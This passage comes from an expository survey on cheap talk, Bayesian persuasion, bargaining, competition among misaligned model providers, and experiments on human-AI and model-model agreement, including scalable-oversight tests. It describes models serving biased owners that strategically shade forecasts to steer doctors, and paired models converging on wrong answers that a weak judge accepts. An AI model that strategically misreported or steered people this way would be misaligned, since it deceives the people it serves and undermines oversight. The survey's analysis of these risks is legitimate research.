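Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal a result once it is known. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, uses this assumption to distinguish persuasion from cheap talk, in which the informed party can lie. A prosecutor who could lie would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him. A calibration record partly replaces the assumption that results can't be falsified. If a model announced 0.5 for all 100 defendants, the record would soon show that only 30 were guilty. The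 calibration requirement therefore rules out that lie but still allows the prosecutor's best strategy.

The same arithmetic applies to medicine. Under the doctor's utility table from earlier, treating becomes the best action when the probability of illness reaches two thirds. If 40 of 100 patients are ill, a drug company's model could announce a probability of two thirds for 60 patients, including all 40 who are ill, and 0 for the rest. The doctor would then treat 60 patients instead of 40. The doctor's own observations make this harder, because a doctor who has also noticed a reassuring sign won't treat a patient whose forecast barely reaches the threshold.

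### How much a biased adviser can convey

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and can't be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium a biased sender reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

The standard example is about choosing a number, here a dose. The right dose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The model knows θ, but the doctor doesn't. The doctor wants to give θ, while the model's owner wants a dose of θ + b, where b is the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the dose given and the dose it wants.

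Exact reports can't work here because if the doctor took the reported number at face value, the model would add b to it. Intervals can work because a small exaggeration usually leaves the report unchanged, while moving to the next interval would raise the dose by more than the owner wants.

The boundaries must make the owner indifferent. When the doctor hears an interval, the best dose is its midpoint. If θ lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the dose that the owner wants, θ + b, must be halfway between the two midpoints. This requires each interval to be 4b longer than the one below it. N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if

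2bN(N − 1) < 1.

At a bias of 1/20, N can be at most 3, since three intervals give 0.6 and four would give 1.2. The intervals are then:

| Right dose | Length of interval | Dose given |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The reports are more precise for low doses because a low recommendation from a model biased upwards is more believable. With these three messages, the doctor's average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if the doctor knew nothing and always gave 0.5.

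At a bias of 1/4 or more, no equilibrium has two or more intervals, so the model can convey nothing. At any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the doctor ignores every message and the model has no reason to send a meaningful one.

### What more rounds can add

*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message even when only one side has information. The uninformed party helps make random choices through what Forges calls a jointly controlled lottery. Both parties name a random number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, and the last two digits of the sum decide what happens next. If one party is equally likely to pick any of the numbers, the other can't influence the result.

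In 2004, Krishna and Morgan used such a lottery to extend the dose example to two rounds of messages. When the bias is 0.3, a single message conveys no information.

1. The model reports whether the right dose is between 0.04 and 0.97. If it is, the doctor gives 0.51 and the conversation ends.
2. If it isn't, a lottery ends the conversation with a probability of about 77%. The doctor then gives 0.41, the average of the remaining possible doses.
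3. Otherwise the model reports whether the dose is at the low end or the high end, and the doctor gives 0.02 or 0.99.

The lottery makes it risky for the model to claim that the dose is at one of the ends, since the doctor may have to act on that vague report alone. The risk is just large enough that the model has no reason to misreport in any state. Still, the doctor's average squared error falls only from 0.083 to 0.079, and even the best equilibrium of this type does hardly better.

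Two rounds of this kind can convey some information for biases up to 1/√8, or about 0.35. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) find that for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, every additional round makes both sides slightly better off. They prove this only for simple conversations, in which at most one possible message and one possible lottery result in each round let the talk continue.

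For smaller biases there is little left to gain. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares direct conversation with mediation, in which a neutral mediator hears the informed party's report and recommends an action. When the bias b is below 1/8, two rounds of talk do as well as the best mediator, with an average squared error of b(1 − b)/3. At a bias of 1/20 that is 0.0158, compared with 0.0159 for a single message. Between 1/8 and 1/2, a mediator who adds random noise to the recommendations does better than any conversation of limited length. Above 1/2, neither talk nor mediation helps.

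The doctor can do far better by giving up some control. Goltsman and colleagues prove that the best binding rule lets the informed party choose any dose up to a cap, which is 1 − b when the bias b is at most 1/2. At a bias of 1/20, the model would choose its owner's favourite dose up to 0.95. The doctor's average squared error would be 0.0023, about a seventh of the lowest error any conversation can achieve. Doses below the cap are slightly too high, but they make full use of the model's information. The doctor has to commit to the rule in advance, because after seeing the chosen dose the doctor would want to subtract the bias, and the model would start exaggerating again.

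A doctor and a model also work together on many cases, so the doctor could try to enforce honesty by threatening to ignore a model that misleads. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies repeated advice on a series of unrelated decisions and confirms that some equilibria give the decision-maker the best possible result. But carrying out the threat would hurt both sides, so they would prefer to renegotiate, and no outcome close to the decision-maker's best survives renegotiation. The outcomes that survive are typically compromises between the two sides' interests.

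### Agreement as a division of gains

Two parties can also reach a compromise by exchanging messages. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, the parties take turns as they do in an agreement protocol, but their messages are proposals for dividing something of value. One party proposes a division, and the other accepts or makes a counteroffer in the next round. Each round of delay reduces the value of whatever they eventually agree on.

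Suppose the doctor and the model's owner disagree about 100 patients. Each gains one unit for every patient who receives the care that it prefers, and each round of delay reduces these gains by 10%, which gives a discount factor of 0.9. Let v be the share that a party can secure when it is its turn to propose. The other party could refuse and secure v one round later, which is worth 0.9v now, so it accepts 0.9v and nothing less. The proposer keeps the rest, which means that v = 1 − 0.9v. In general, with an equal discount factor d, the proposer receives

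1/(1 + d),

which is 1/1.9 or 52.6% in this example. The model's owner, who proposes first, decides the care of about 53 patients and the doctor that of 47. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if neither side can make threats that it wouldn't carry out.

When the discount factors differ, the proposer receives (1 − r)/(1 − pr), where p is the proposer's factor and r is the other party's. If a busy doctor has a factor of 0.8 and the owner still has 0.9, the owner's share rises to 71% when the model proposes first. Even when proposing first, the doctor gets only 36%. An owner whose model loses nothing by waiting would get nearly everything.

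The parties agree in the first round because both would lose by waiting. Unlike in the earlier protocols, they learn nothing about the patients from each other's offers. Rubinstein's model assumes that both already know what each division is worth to the other. If they don't, they have to settle the facts and the division in the same exchange, and the earlier convergence proofs don't cover that case.

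### Several models with different aims

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition among models can substitute for a model that shares the user's aims. Their setting is a four-stage game in which the user can consult several models, none of which shares those aims.

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model replies at any point in any conversation. Releasing a model with fixed weights amounts to such a commitment.
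2. The doctor learns all the rules and decides how to question the models and how to act on their answers.
3. A patient arrives. The doctor sees one set of features, and all the models see another.
4. The doctor holds a private conversation with each model and chooses an action. The providers' payoffs depend on this action and on the outcome.

The results concern Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own model.

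The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions comes close to the doctor's. Let u(a, y) be the doctor's utility from action a under outcome y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's. There must be weights wᵢ that aren't negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and outcome,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + ... + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the providers' utility functions. Collina and colleagues call the condition approximate market alignment.

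Suppose two drug companies each offer a model. Each company's utility equals the doctor's, plus a bonus of 0.2 when the doctor prescribes that company's drug. The average of the two companies' utilities is then the doctor's utility plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Subtracting the constant 0.1 leaves the doctor's utility, so ε is 0.

The condition is harder to meet if prescribing nothing is also an option. The average then includes a bonus of 0.1 for either drug and none for leaving the patient untreated. No single constant can match both values, and the best one leaves ε at 0.05. Adding more providers to the market doesn't remove a bias they all share, because averaging only cancels biases that point in different directions.

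### Why competition helps

The simplest theorem applies when a single aligned model (one with the doctor's own utility function) could always lead the doctor to the best action given everyone's evidence. This condition holds, for instance, if messages are long enough to contain all the features that the models see. Under this condition, the doctor's expected utility in every Nash equilibrium is within 2ε of what the aligned model would provide.

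To see why, suppose the doctor does worse than this in some equilibrium. Any provider could switch to the rule an aligned model would use. The doctor would then learn the best action and take it, with the same result whichever provider switched. The weighted average of the providers' gains from this change is within 2ε of the doctor's gain. If the doctor would gain more than 2ε, the average is positive, so at least one provider would gain too. That provider would switch, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

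In another courtroom example from the paper, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge gets a utility of 2 from a just verdict and 1 from an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting the guilty, 1 for convicting the innocent and 0 for any acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 for acquitting the innocent, 1 for acquitting the guilty and 0 for any conviction. The judge's utility is therefore the sum of the two lawyers' utilities.

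Hearing both lawyers helps the judge only if each lawyer takes the other into account. If they ignore each other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts by default. The defence lawyer presents all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as a single group, in which each defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge acquits them. The judge's average utility is 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone. If each lawyer takes the other into account, that outcome is not an equilibrium, because the prosecutor would gain by exposing the guilty defendants in the acquitted group. In every equilibrium, the judge gets the full utility of 2.

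The lawyers in this example care somewhat about the truth, but the prosecutor from *Bayesian Persuasion* gets 1 for any conviction, and a matching defence lawyer would get 1 for any acquittal. No weighted average of these two payoffs depends on whether the defendant is guilty, so ε would be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

### Weaker requirements on the models and the user

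An aligned model may be able to convey only approximately how good each action is. For this case, Collina and colleagues have the doctor follow two fixed rules: honestly report the expected utility of each action in every round, and choose by quantal response at the end. Under quantal response, the doctor chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is the action's expected utility and λ sets how reliably the doctor picks the best one. With λ at 10 and two actions worth 0.85 and 0.83, the doctor would choose the better one about 55% of the time. Quantal response makes the doctor's behaviour change gradually with the evidence, so it matters less which provider supplied that evidence.

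If the evidence also satisfies the substitutes condition of Frongillo and colleagues, the doctor comes close to the utility of pooling all the evidence. The shortfall comes from three losses: 2ε for misalignment, an estimation error that shrinks with more rounds, and at most log(m)/λ for the doctor's imperfect choices among m actions. A larger λ improves the doctor's choices but makes them more sensitive to estimation errors. With four actions, keeping each of the last two losses to 0.1 takes more than 10²⁵ rounds by the paper's formula. The proof also treats the accuracy bound of Frongillo and colleagues, which is an average over cases, as if it held in almost every case, and fixing this would require even more rounds.

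Another version of the game avoids these assumptions. The doctor tests every model, finds the one that leads to the best decisions on average, and uses only that model. In every equilibrium, the doctor's utility is within 2ε of what an aligned model would provide, whatever the distribution of evidence. As before, if the doctor were losing more than 2ε, at least one provider would gain by switching to the aligned model's rule, because the switch would win the doctor's business.

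This looks like the most practical result, since hospitals already test products before buying them. But the test has to measure how good the doctor's decisions are with each model, because the prosecutor's forecasts would pass a calibration test.

### Experiments with competing models

Collina and colleagues first tested whether weighted averages of misaligned models come close to a given utility function. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate 1,000 ethical scenarios from the viewpoint of an ordinary person and used these ratings as the "human" utility. They then had the same model rate the scenarios under 100 rewordings of the prompt, each standing for an imperfect attempt at alignment. In a similar test with films, they used each film's average rating from real viewers as the human utility.

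| Method, using all 100 versions | Reduction in squared error, ethics | Reduction in squared error, films |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights that add up to 1 | about 52% | about 71% |
| Best weights with any total | about 52% | about 75% |

Both reductions are relative to the best single version. The results were similar when the versions came from six clearly different starting points, such as those of a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films.

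The simple average did much worse than the best weights, and for films it did worse than the best single version. This counts against one of the paper's reasons for expecting market alignment, which is that if every developer aims at the user's utility and misses at random, the errors should cancel in a simple average. Under that assumption, with four actions and ten possible outcomes, about 1,500 independent models would bring ε down to 0.05 with 95% probability. The rewordings apparently shared errors that averaging didn't remove.

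The theorems also require a stricter measure of closeness than the experiments used. In the theorems, ε is the largest gap over all actions and outcomes, while the experiments report an average squared gap. A mixture could be accurate for most films but far off for a few, and those few would determine ε.

In further experiments, Collina and colleagues simulated the game in which the user picks one model, with five or six providers, a handful of possible states and one round of messages. They computed the worst equilibrium for the user and also let the providers take turns improving their offers until none could gain. The user's utility never fell below the guaranteed level. In some cases it equaled that level, so the bound can't be improved in general. Going from one provider to two brought a large improvement in most cases.

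These simulations assume much of what a real market would have to achieve. The providers must find an equilibrium, which is computationally hard even in simpler games, and the user must draw the right conclusions from all the models' reports. All users must want the same thing. The providers must also commit to fixed models, which fits current practice but may not fit systems that keep learning after release. A Nash equilibrium only excludes gains from one provider acting alone, so the theorems don't rule out collusion between providers.

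### Learning the human's utility from choices

An aligned model still needs to know what the human wants. Filling in a utility table is difficult, but the human's choices provide some of the same information. Suppose the model knows every entry in the doctor's table except the value of treating a healthy patient. If the doctor treats at a 70% probability of illness, that value must be at least 0.43. If the doctor also orders a test at 60%, the value can be at most 0.6. Seeing what the doctor chooses at 66% would cut this range roughly in half, and a few more well-chosen cases would give a close estimate.

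This works only if the model has the doctor's forecast. When the model gives a patient a 60% chance of being ill and the doctor treats the patient, the doctor may mind needless treatment less than the model assumed, or may have noticed a sign of illness. The choice alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Written scenarios that state the probability would separate the two, if the doctor accepts the stated number.

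Real choices are also inconsistent, and how often a person chooses each action can help show how strongly they prefer one, whereas a single choice would show only which they preferred. If a doctor follows quantal response and treats 60% of patients with the same forecast while testing the other 40%, the doctor values treating more than testing by ln(1.5)/λ, or about 0.04 if λ is 10. But the frequencies alone can't separate λ from the size of the preference. A doctor with strong preferences who chooses erratically can treat the same share of patients as one with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

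A model can work with fewer choices if it searches only among mixtures of existing utility functions. Collina and colleagues tried this with answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys. For each respondent, they used some of the questions to fit weights on the opinions of up to nine language models, then predicted the respondent's answers to the other questions. The fitted mixtures had lower error than the best single model on all four groups of questions that the paper presents, and the error generally fell with more models.

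A conflict of interest remains even after the model learns the human's utility function. A model that serves someone else can use that knowledge to persuade the human more effectively. The prosecutor's investigation worked so well because the prosecutor knew exactly how sure the judge had to be to convict.

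## Experiments with language models and people

The convergence theorems apply to parties whose reports match the outcomes, even after taking the other party's last message into account. Only experiments can show whether language models and people make such reports, and whether listeners use them well. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which can hold thousands of conversations cheaply, and there is less evidence on people.

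### Two agents in one maze

In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, two agents must find their way through a maze, a task that Davidson and colleagues designed in 2025. The maze is a six-by-six grid in which about 30% of the squares are walls and one correct path leads from the top left corner to the bottom right. One agent sees a random half of the squares, and the other sees the rest. Before every step, the agents take turns sending four messages, and then they make the move that the last speaker considers most likely to be right. The attempt ends if they make a wrong move.

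Some of the agents were small neural networks that Shi and colleagues trained for this task. They trained a new one from scratch for every round, so any improvement from one round to the next had to come from the messages. The networks' success rate rose steadily over the four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but stagnated when they exchanged actions.

On one hard move, where the correct direction was down, the networks reported these probabilities:

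| Round | Speaker | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 39% | 49% |
| 2 | B | 89% | 11% |
| 3 | A | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | B | 99% | 1% |

If the agents had exchanged actions, A's first message would have been "right", and B couldn't have known that A considered "down" almost as likely.

Shi and colleagues then tested their correction for biased reports. They distorted the confidence of the messages and, in some runs, also pulled each message towards the partner's previous one. Without the correction, performance fell sharply and kept falling over the rounds. When only confidence was distorted, a correction that used just the current message recovered a substantial part of the lost success. When the messages were also pulled towards the partner's, a correction that also used the partner's previous message recovered nearly all of it.

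This supports the premise that calibration should hold given the other party's last message. The test was easy, though, because the correction had exactly the information needed to reverse the distortion.

### Language models that state their own probabilities

Shi and colleagues also gave the task to four OpenAI models: GPT-5, the older GPT-4.1 mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. Each model played both agents in 30 mazes, with ten attempts per maze. Nobody had trained these models to read each other's messages, so they had to infer from the prompt what a partner's "70% down" meant for their own half of the maze.

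Stating probabilities worked about as well as naming a move, or worse, for three of the models and slightly better for GPT-4.1 mini. Shi and colleagues then trained the same kind of correction on 100 other mazes and applied it to the stated probabilities. For every model, this at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds compared with the uncorrected probabilities.

A small gain in accuracy per move can double the success rate, because a path has at least ten moves and all of them must be right. If the moves succeed independently, raising the accuracy per move from 80% to 86% raises the chance of ten correct moves from 11% to 22%. Even with the correction, the language models performed far worse than the networks trained on mazes.

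Much of the gain may also come from a regularity in the mazes: the path runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested a rule based only on this fact, which replaced a model's message with 50% down and 50% right whenever the model's most likely move was up or left. For GPT-5.4 nano, the rule did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, so it had apparently learned more than this regularity. Mazes with random start and end points would remove the regularity.

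Another weakness of the comparison with actions is that only the probabilities went through a correction trained on solved mazes. A correction for actions might have helped too, for instance by replacing "up" with "down" or "right".

Shi and colleagues also measured conversation calibration directly and found that the correction greatly reduced the error in all four models. They grouped moves by the speaker's four probabilities and the partner's four, with ten intervals for each probability. The 30 mazes contain only a few hundred moves, so many groups probably hold a single move. In such a group, a message of 50% down and 50% right has an error of 0.71, even if the speaker is right to be undecided. If the correction makes the messages for many moves similar, those moves fall into the same group, where such errors can cancel. Part of the measured improvement could therefore come from the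 grouping.

Another way to get probabilities from a model is to ask it the same question ten times and count the answers. For GPT-4.1 mini, this worked better than stated probabilities and about as well as the correction. For GPT-5.4 nano, it worked no better than stated probabilities. The difference fits the theory, because GPT-5.4 nano's counted probabilities were badly overconfident except when all ten answers matched.

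In the most surprising result, Shi and colleagues let GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano read their partner's full free-text response, including any reasoning, and success was close to zero in every round. An agent sees only 18 squares and could have listed them all in a few lines. Its partner would then have had the whole maze, and GPT-5.4 nano solves more than 85% of these mazes when it can see everything. In theory, complete information can't make a perfect reasoner worse off, so these models evidently either failed to send the useful information or failed to use it.

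Free text may do better under other conditions. The prompt told the models to hurry, and their reasoning was limited to 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words. All four models are also smaller or older than the best available in late 2026. The results show that a speaker's numbers can be useless until someone corrects them, but not how large the benefit would be for stronger models or in a less regular task.

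### Pairs of models that agree on a wrong answer

Information is clearly divided in the maze, but two models can also disagree when they have seen the same question. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements with difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept the 620 questions on which one model of a pair was initially right and the other wrong. In each turn, each model read the other's reasoning, listed the points of conflict and chose whether to keep its answer or switch. The conversation ended when the models agreed, or after five turns. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

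The pairs agreed in at least 96% of cases. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap". The final answers nearly determine how often these traps occur, because the weaker model, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

| Pair | Shared wrong answer | Final answer right | Right if one always followed the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | about 40% | 59% | 65% |
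| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 28% to 32% | 68% | 65% |

GPT-4o and Claude did worse by talking than they would have by adopting Claude's first answer. They settled on a wrong answer for about a third of the questions from GPQA and SuperGPQA, but for about 60% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. These figures cover only questions on which the models disagreed at first.

The pairs differed because some models were better than others at telling when to give in. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or dropped a right or a wrong answer, which gives these switching rates per turn:

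| Model | Switched when its own answer was right | Switched when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o was as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so its agreement was almost no evidence that Claude was right. Kimi was much more likely to switch when its answer was wrong. Instructions to be more or less agreeable made little difference. On the 126 GPQA questions for GPT-4o and Claude, the final answer was right 84 to 86 times, whichever model received the instructions.

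Jiang and colleagues attribute good results to calibration. They asked the models for low, medium or high confidence, counted these as 25%, 50% and 75%, and measured the squared error. The error was 0.07 to 0.14 when a model ended a turn with the right answer and 0.41 to 0.55 when it ended with a wrong one. But a model that always reported high confidence would have an error of 0.06 on right answers and 0.56 on wrong ones. The measured errors are close to these, so they mainly show that the models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

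These pairs agreed quickly, but nobody checked whether they had conversation calibration, which is enough to guarantee quick agreement. Models may also agree because one defers easily, and an observer who sees only the agreement can't tell this from a real exchange of reasons. The weaker model at the end didn't guard against this, since it accepted nearly everything the pairs agreed on.

Conversations in which two models tried to agree led to the right answer more often than debates in which each model had to defend its first answer. The final answer was right 62% of the time after a conversation and 49% after a debate, averaged over twelve combinations of judge, pair of models and question collection. Judges who read separate arguments from two models that had not exchanged messages were right 57% of the time.

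### Protecting what the human already knows

A model like GPT-4o can be talked out of a right answer, and so can a doctor. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, designed a protocol that limits this kind of harm. The human and the AI exchange sets of possible answers, along with any text they like:

1. The human names a set of candidate answers, such as two possible diagnoses.
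2. The AI gives every possible answer a score, which is 1 minus the probability it assigns to that answer.
3. The AI replies with its own set. It keeps an answer from the human's set if the score is at most τ, and adds an answer from outside that set if the score is at most λ.
4. The human revises their set or ends the conversation.
5. When the truth becomes known, the algorithm adjusts τ and λ for the next case.

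In the experiments, a case counts as harmful if the AI ever leaves out the right answer while the human's set contains it. It counts as a missed chance to help if both final sets lack the right answer. The user chooses a limit for each kind of error. If the limit for harm is ε, the algorithm updates τ by

new τ = max(0, τ + η(E − ε)),

where E is 1 for a harmful case and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the steps. With ε at 0.05, one harmful case raises τ by 19 times as much as a harmless case lowers it. The threshold therefore settles where about one case in 20 is harmful. The same rule adjusts λ.

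After T cases, the share of harmful cases is at most

ε + (1 + η)/(ηT).

With ε at 0.05, η at 0.1 and 1,000 cases, this bound is 6.1%. The proof relies on the fact that no score exceeds 1. Once τ reaches 1, the AI keeps all of the human's candidates and can do no harm, so τ can never rise above 1 + η. Every harmful case beyond the permitted share raises τ by η, so there can be at most (1 + η)/η of them.

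The guarantee holds for any human, however badly they reason, and it needs far fewer cases than the theorems on agreement. But it doesn't limit the size of the AI's sets, so an AI could avoid all harm by listing every possible answer, which would be useless. The limit on harm is also a share of all cases, so if the human has the right answer in only half of them, a 5% limit allows the AI to leave it out in 10% of that half.

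Noorani and colleagues first tested the protocol on simulated patients. GPT-4o mini played the human. It received the patient's demographic details and a few symptoms, and always kept two candidate diagnoses. DeepSeek-Chat played the AI and received other symptoms. The error rates settled near their limits. When the researchers loosened the limit on harm, the simulated human gave up correct diagnoses more often. When they tightened the limit on missed chances, it recovered from wrong ones more often. These results show that the algorithm works, but not how doctors behave, because a language model played the doctor.

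They then recruited 50 people online, who each did 20 trials. A participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, as a range of three consecutive numbers. The AI analysed a noisy copy of the picture and replied with its own set. The participant then saw the picture again for half a second, along with the AI's set, and revised the range. After one more reply from the AI, the participant gave a final answer. Each participant worked with one of three versions of the algorithm:

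| Version | Limit on harm | Limit on missed chances |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

People paid attention to the AI's sets. In version A, participants whose first range was right abandoned it in 35.3% of the trials where the AI made a harmful error and 5.1% of those where it didn't. In version B, participants whose first range was wrong found the right number in 35.8% of the trials where the AI's set contained it and 6.4% of those where it didn't.

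These comparisons probably overstate the AI's influence. The AI is more likely to be wrong about confusing pictures, and people would also change their minds more often about those. The 35.3% figure must also come from few trials, because Version A had about 330 trials and a harm rate near 5% would leave only about 17 with a harmful error.

Comparing the versions is safer because Noorani and colleagues assigned participants to them at random. Compared with version A, participants abandoned right answers more often with version B and recovered from wrong ones less often with version C. But each version had only about 17 participants. Nobody worked without an AI, so the study doesn't show whether the AI improved answers overall.

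For the theory of agreement, the study confirms that people change their reports in response to a model's reports. It can't show whether they change them by the right amount, because the participants never stated how likely they thought each number was.

### Whether human and model should count as equals

Noorani and colleagues object that agreement protocols treat the human and the AI as having similar authority, responsibility and incentives. They argue that the human is accountable for the decision and chooses whether to consult the AI, how far to trust it and when to stop.

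One reply to part of this objection is that agreement protocols treat both parties as sources of evidence without requiring that they have equal authority. In the action protocol of Collina and colleagues, both parties use the human's utility function, and a hospital could run the protocol and still leave the final decision to the doctor. The nine-state example also showed that the parties needn't make equal concessions.

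The agreement theorems require a calibrated human, and a doctor who reports 90% for every patient can prevent agreement forever. The guarantee of Noorani and colleagues covers even that doctor. The agreement theorems also promise improvement only on average. Suppose that, in 100 cases, talking to the model leads the doctor to correct ten mistakes and abandon five correct diagnoses. The average improves, but the doctor is responsible for five patients who would have been better off without the model. A limit on harm addresses this problem directly, though it controls only what the AI shows and not what the doctor finally decides.

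The two approaches could work together. A hospital could let the doctor and the model exchange forecasts and also require the model to keep the doctor's diagnosis on its list unless the evidence against it is strong. Nobody has yet proved what this combination would guarantee.

### How people respond to what others report

Economists tested the older, Bayesian theory on people long before language models existed. McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and private information*, gave participants private information and had them act on it. The participants then saw a public statistic that summarised everyone's actions, acted again, and so on. Perfect Bayesians would end up pooling all their information in this way. The theory roughly predicted what the participants did, but they learned less efficiently than Bayesians would, and they pooled only part of what they knew. (Hanson (1996), in *Correction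 to McKelvey and Page*, published a two-page correction, which anyone who uses the paper's exact figures should consult.)

The result suggests that people can learn from reports in rounds, but that they may agree without using all their information, even where the theory predicts that they will pool all of it. However, the participants saw a summary of a whole group, whereas a doctor hears from one model, whose reports may be based on much better information than the doctor's own.

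*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people saw an AI's confidence next to its prediction. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the AI's confidence was skewed. Cao and colleagues found that seeing the confidence helped, but that it made no difference whether it was calibrated. Researchers had expected better-calibrated confidence to lead to better decisions.

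Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez's explanation fits the theory of agreement well. Ordinary calibration doesn't account for what the human knows and the AI doesn't, so they propose calibrating the AI separately for each level of the human's confidence. This is close to the model's half of conversation calibration, with the human's confidence in place of their last message.

A formula can also combine the human's and the AI's predictions without a conversation. One such formula multiplies the AI's probability for each answer by how often, when that answer is correct, the human gives the response they gave here. Like the earlier calculation with the doctor's sign and the model's scan, it assumes that the human and the AI make independent errors. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the combined forecasts become less calibrated as the AI gets closer to the best possible predictor based on features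 that the human also uses. Their tests with real human judgements of images support this.

The problem remains when a program decides whether the human or the AI should handle each case. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the program must be able to identify the cases where the human is better than the AI. It can't fully do this if the human relies on information the program doesn't have, such as how a patient smells.

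### Can people learn to be calibrated?

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment that casts doubt on whether revealing the outcome of every case, as the protocols do, teaches people to correct their forecasts. The 300 participants, all novices recruited online, judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed a cell type associated with cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the truth after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged new cells without any help.

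The AI was correct about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only the predicted cell type.

At the start, all three groups were far too certain. The fitted curves imply that when participants stated 90%, the true frequency was typically about 65%. Learning the truth after every case hadn't prevented this, and earlier studies cited in the paper also found that such feedback doesn't improve calibration. In the final phase, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was clearly better calibrated, with a stated 90% corresponding to a true frequency of about 77%. The group that had seen the well-calibrated AI's probabilities showed no such improvement.

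The participants had become more cautious in general, but they hadn't learned which cells were difficult. Their ability to tell the two cell types apart improved no more than in the other groups. Someone else can correct this kind of error relatively easily. If a doctor is consistently right 65% of the time when she says 90%, a hospital can convert the number before the model uses it, as Shi and colleagues do with the messages of language models. The hospital would need many of the doctor's past forecasts, and the experiment found large differences between individuals.

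The result also points to a possible conflict between the two halves of an agreement protocol. The theory requires a calibrated model, but a calibrated model that is right 94% of the time must usually sound certain, which is the display that failed to make people more cautious. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's average confidence. Most of them were already overconfident, and their calibration got worse.

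The blood-cell experiment lasted about an hour and used one task, so its results may not apply well to specialists who have received feedback for years. It also tested people after the AI was removed, whereas a doctor in an agreement protocol replies while still exchanging messages with the model.

None of the studies described here tested conversation calibration in people. Shi and colleagues measured it only in language models. Participants in the study by Noorani and colleagues gave ranges without probabilities, and those in the blood-cell experiment never revised a forecast after seeing the AI's. The closest evidence is the 2023 experiment in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Their revised forecasts would probably fail the test, because they would be too low when the AI had reported a high probability of illness and too high when it had reported a low one.

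The blood-cell experiment would need only a small change to test directly whether people as a group are conversation-calibrated. Participants would give a second probability after seeing the AI's. If 100 people each judged 100 cells, there would be 10,000 pairs of reports. Sorting both reports in each pair into ten intervals would give 100 groups with an average of 100 cases, enough to detect errors of ten percentage points or more in most groups. Testing a single person would take many more cases from that person.
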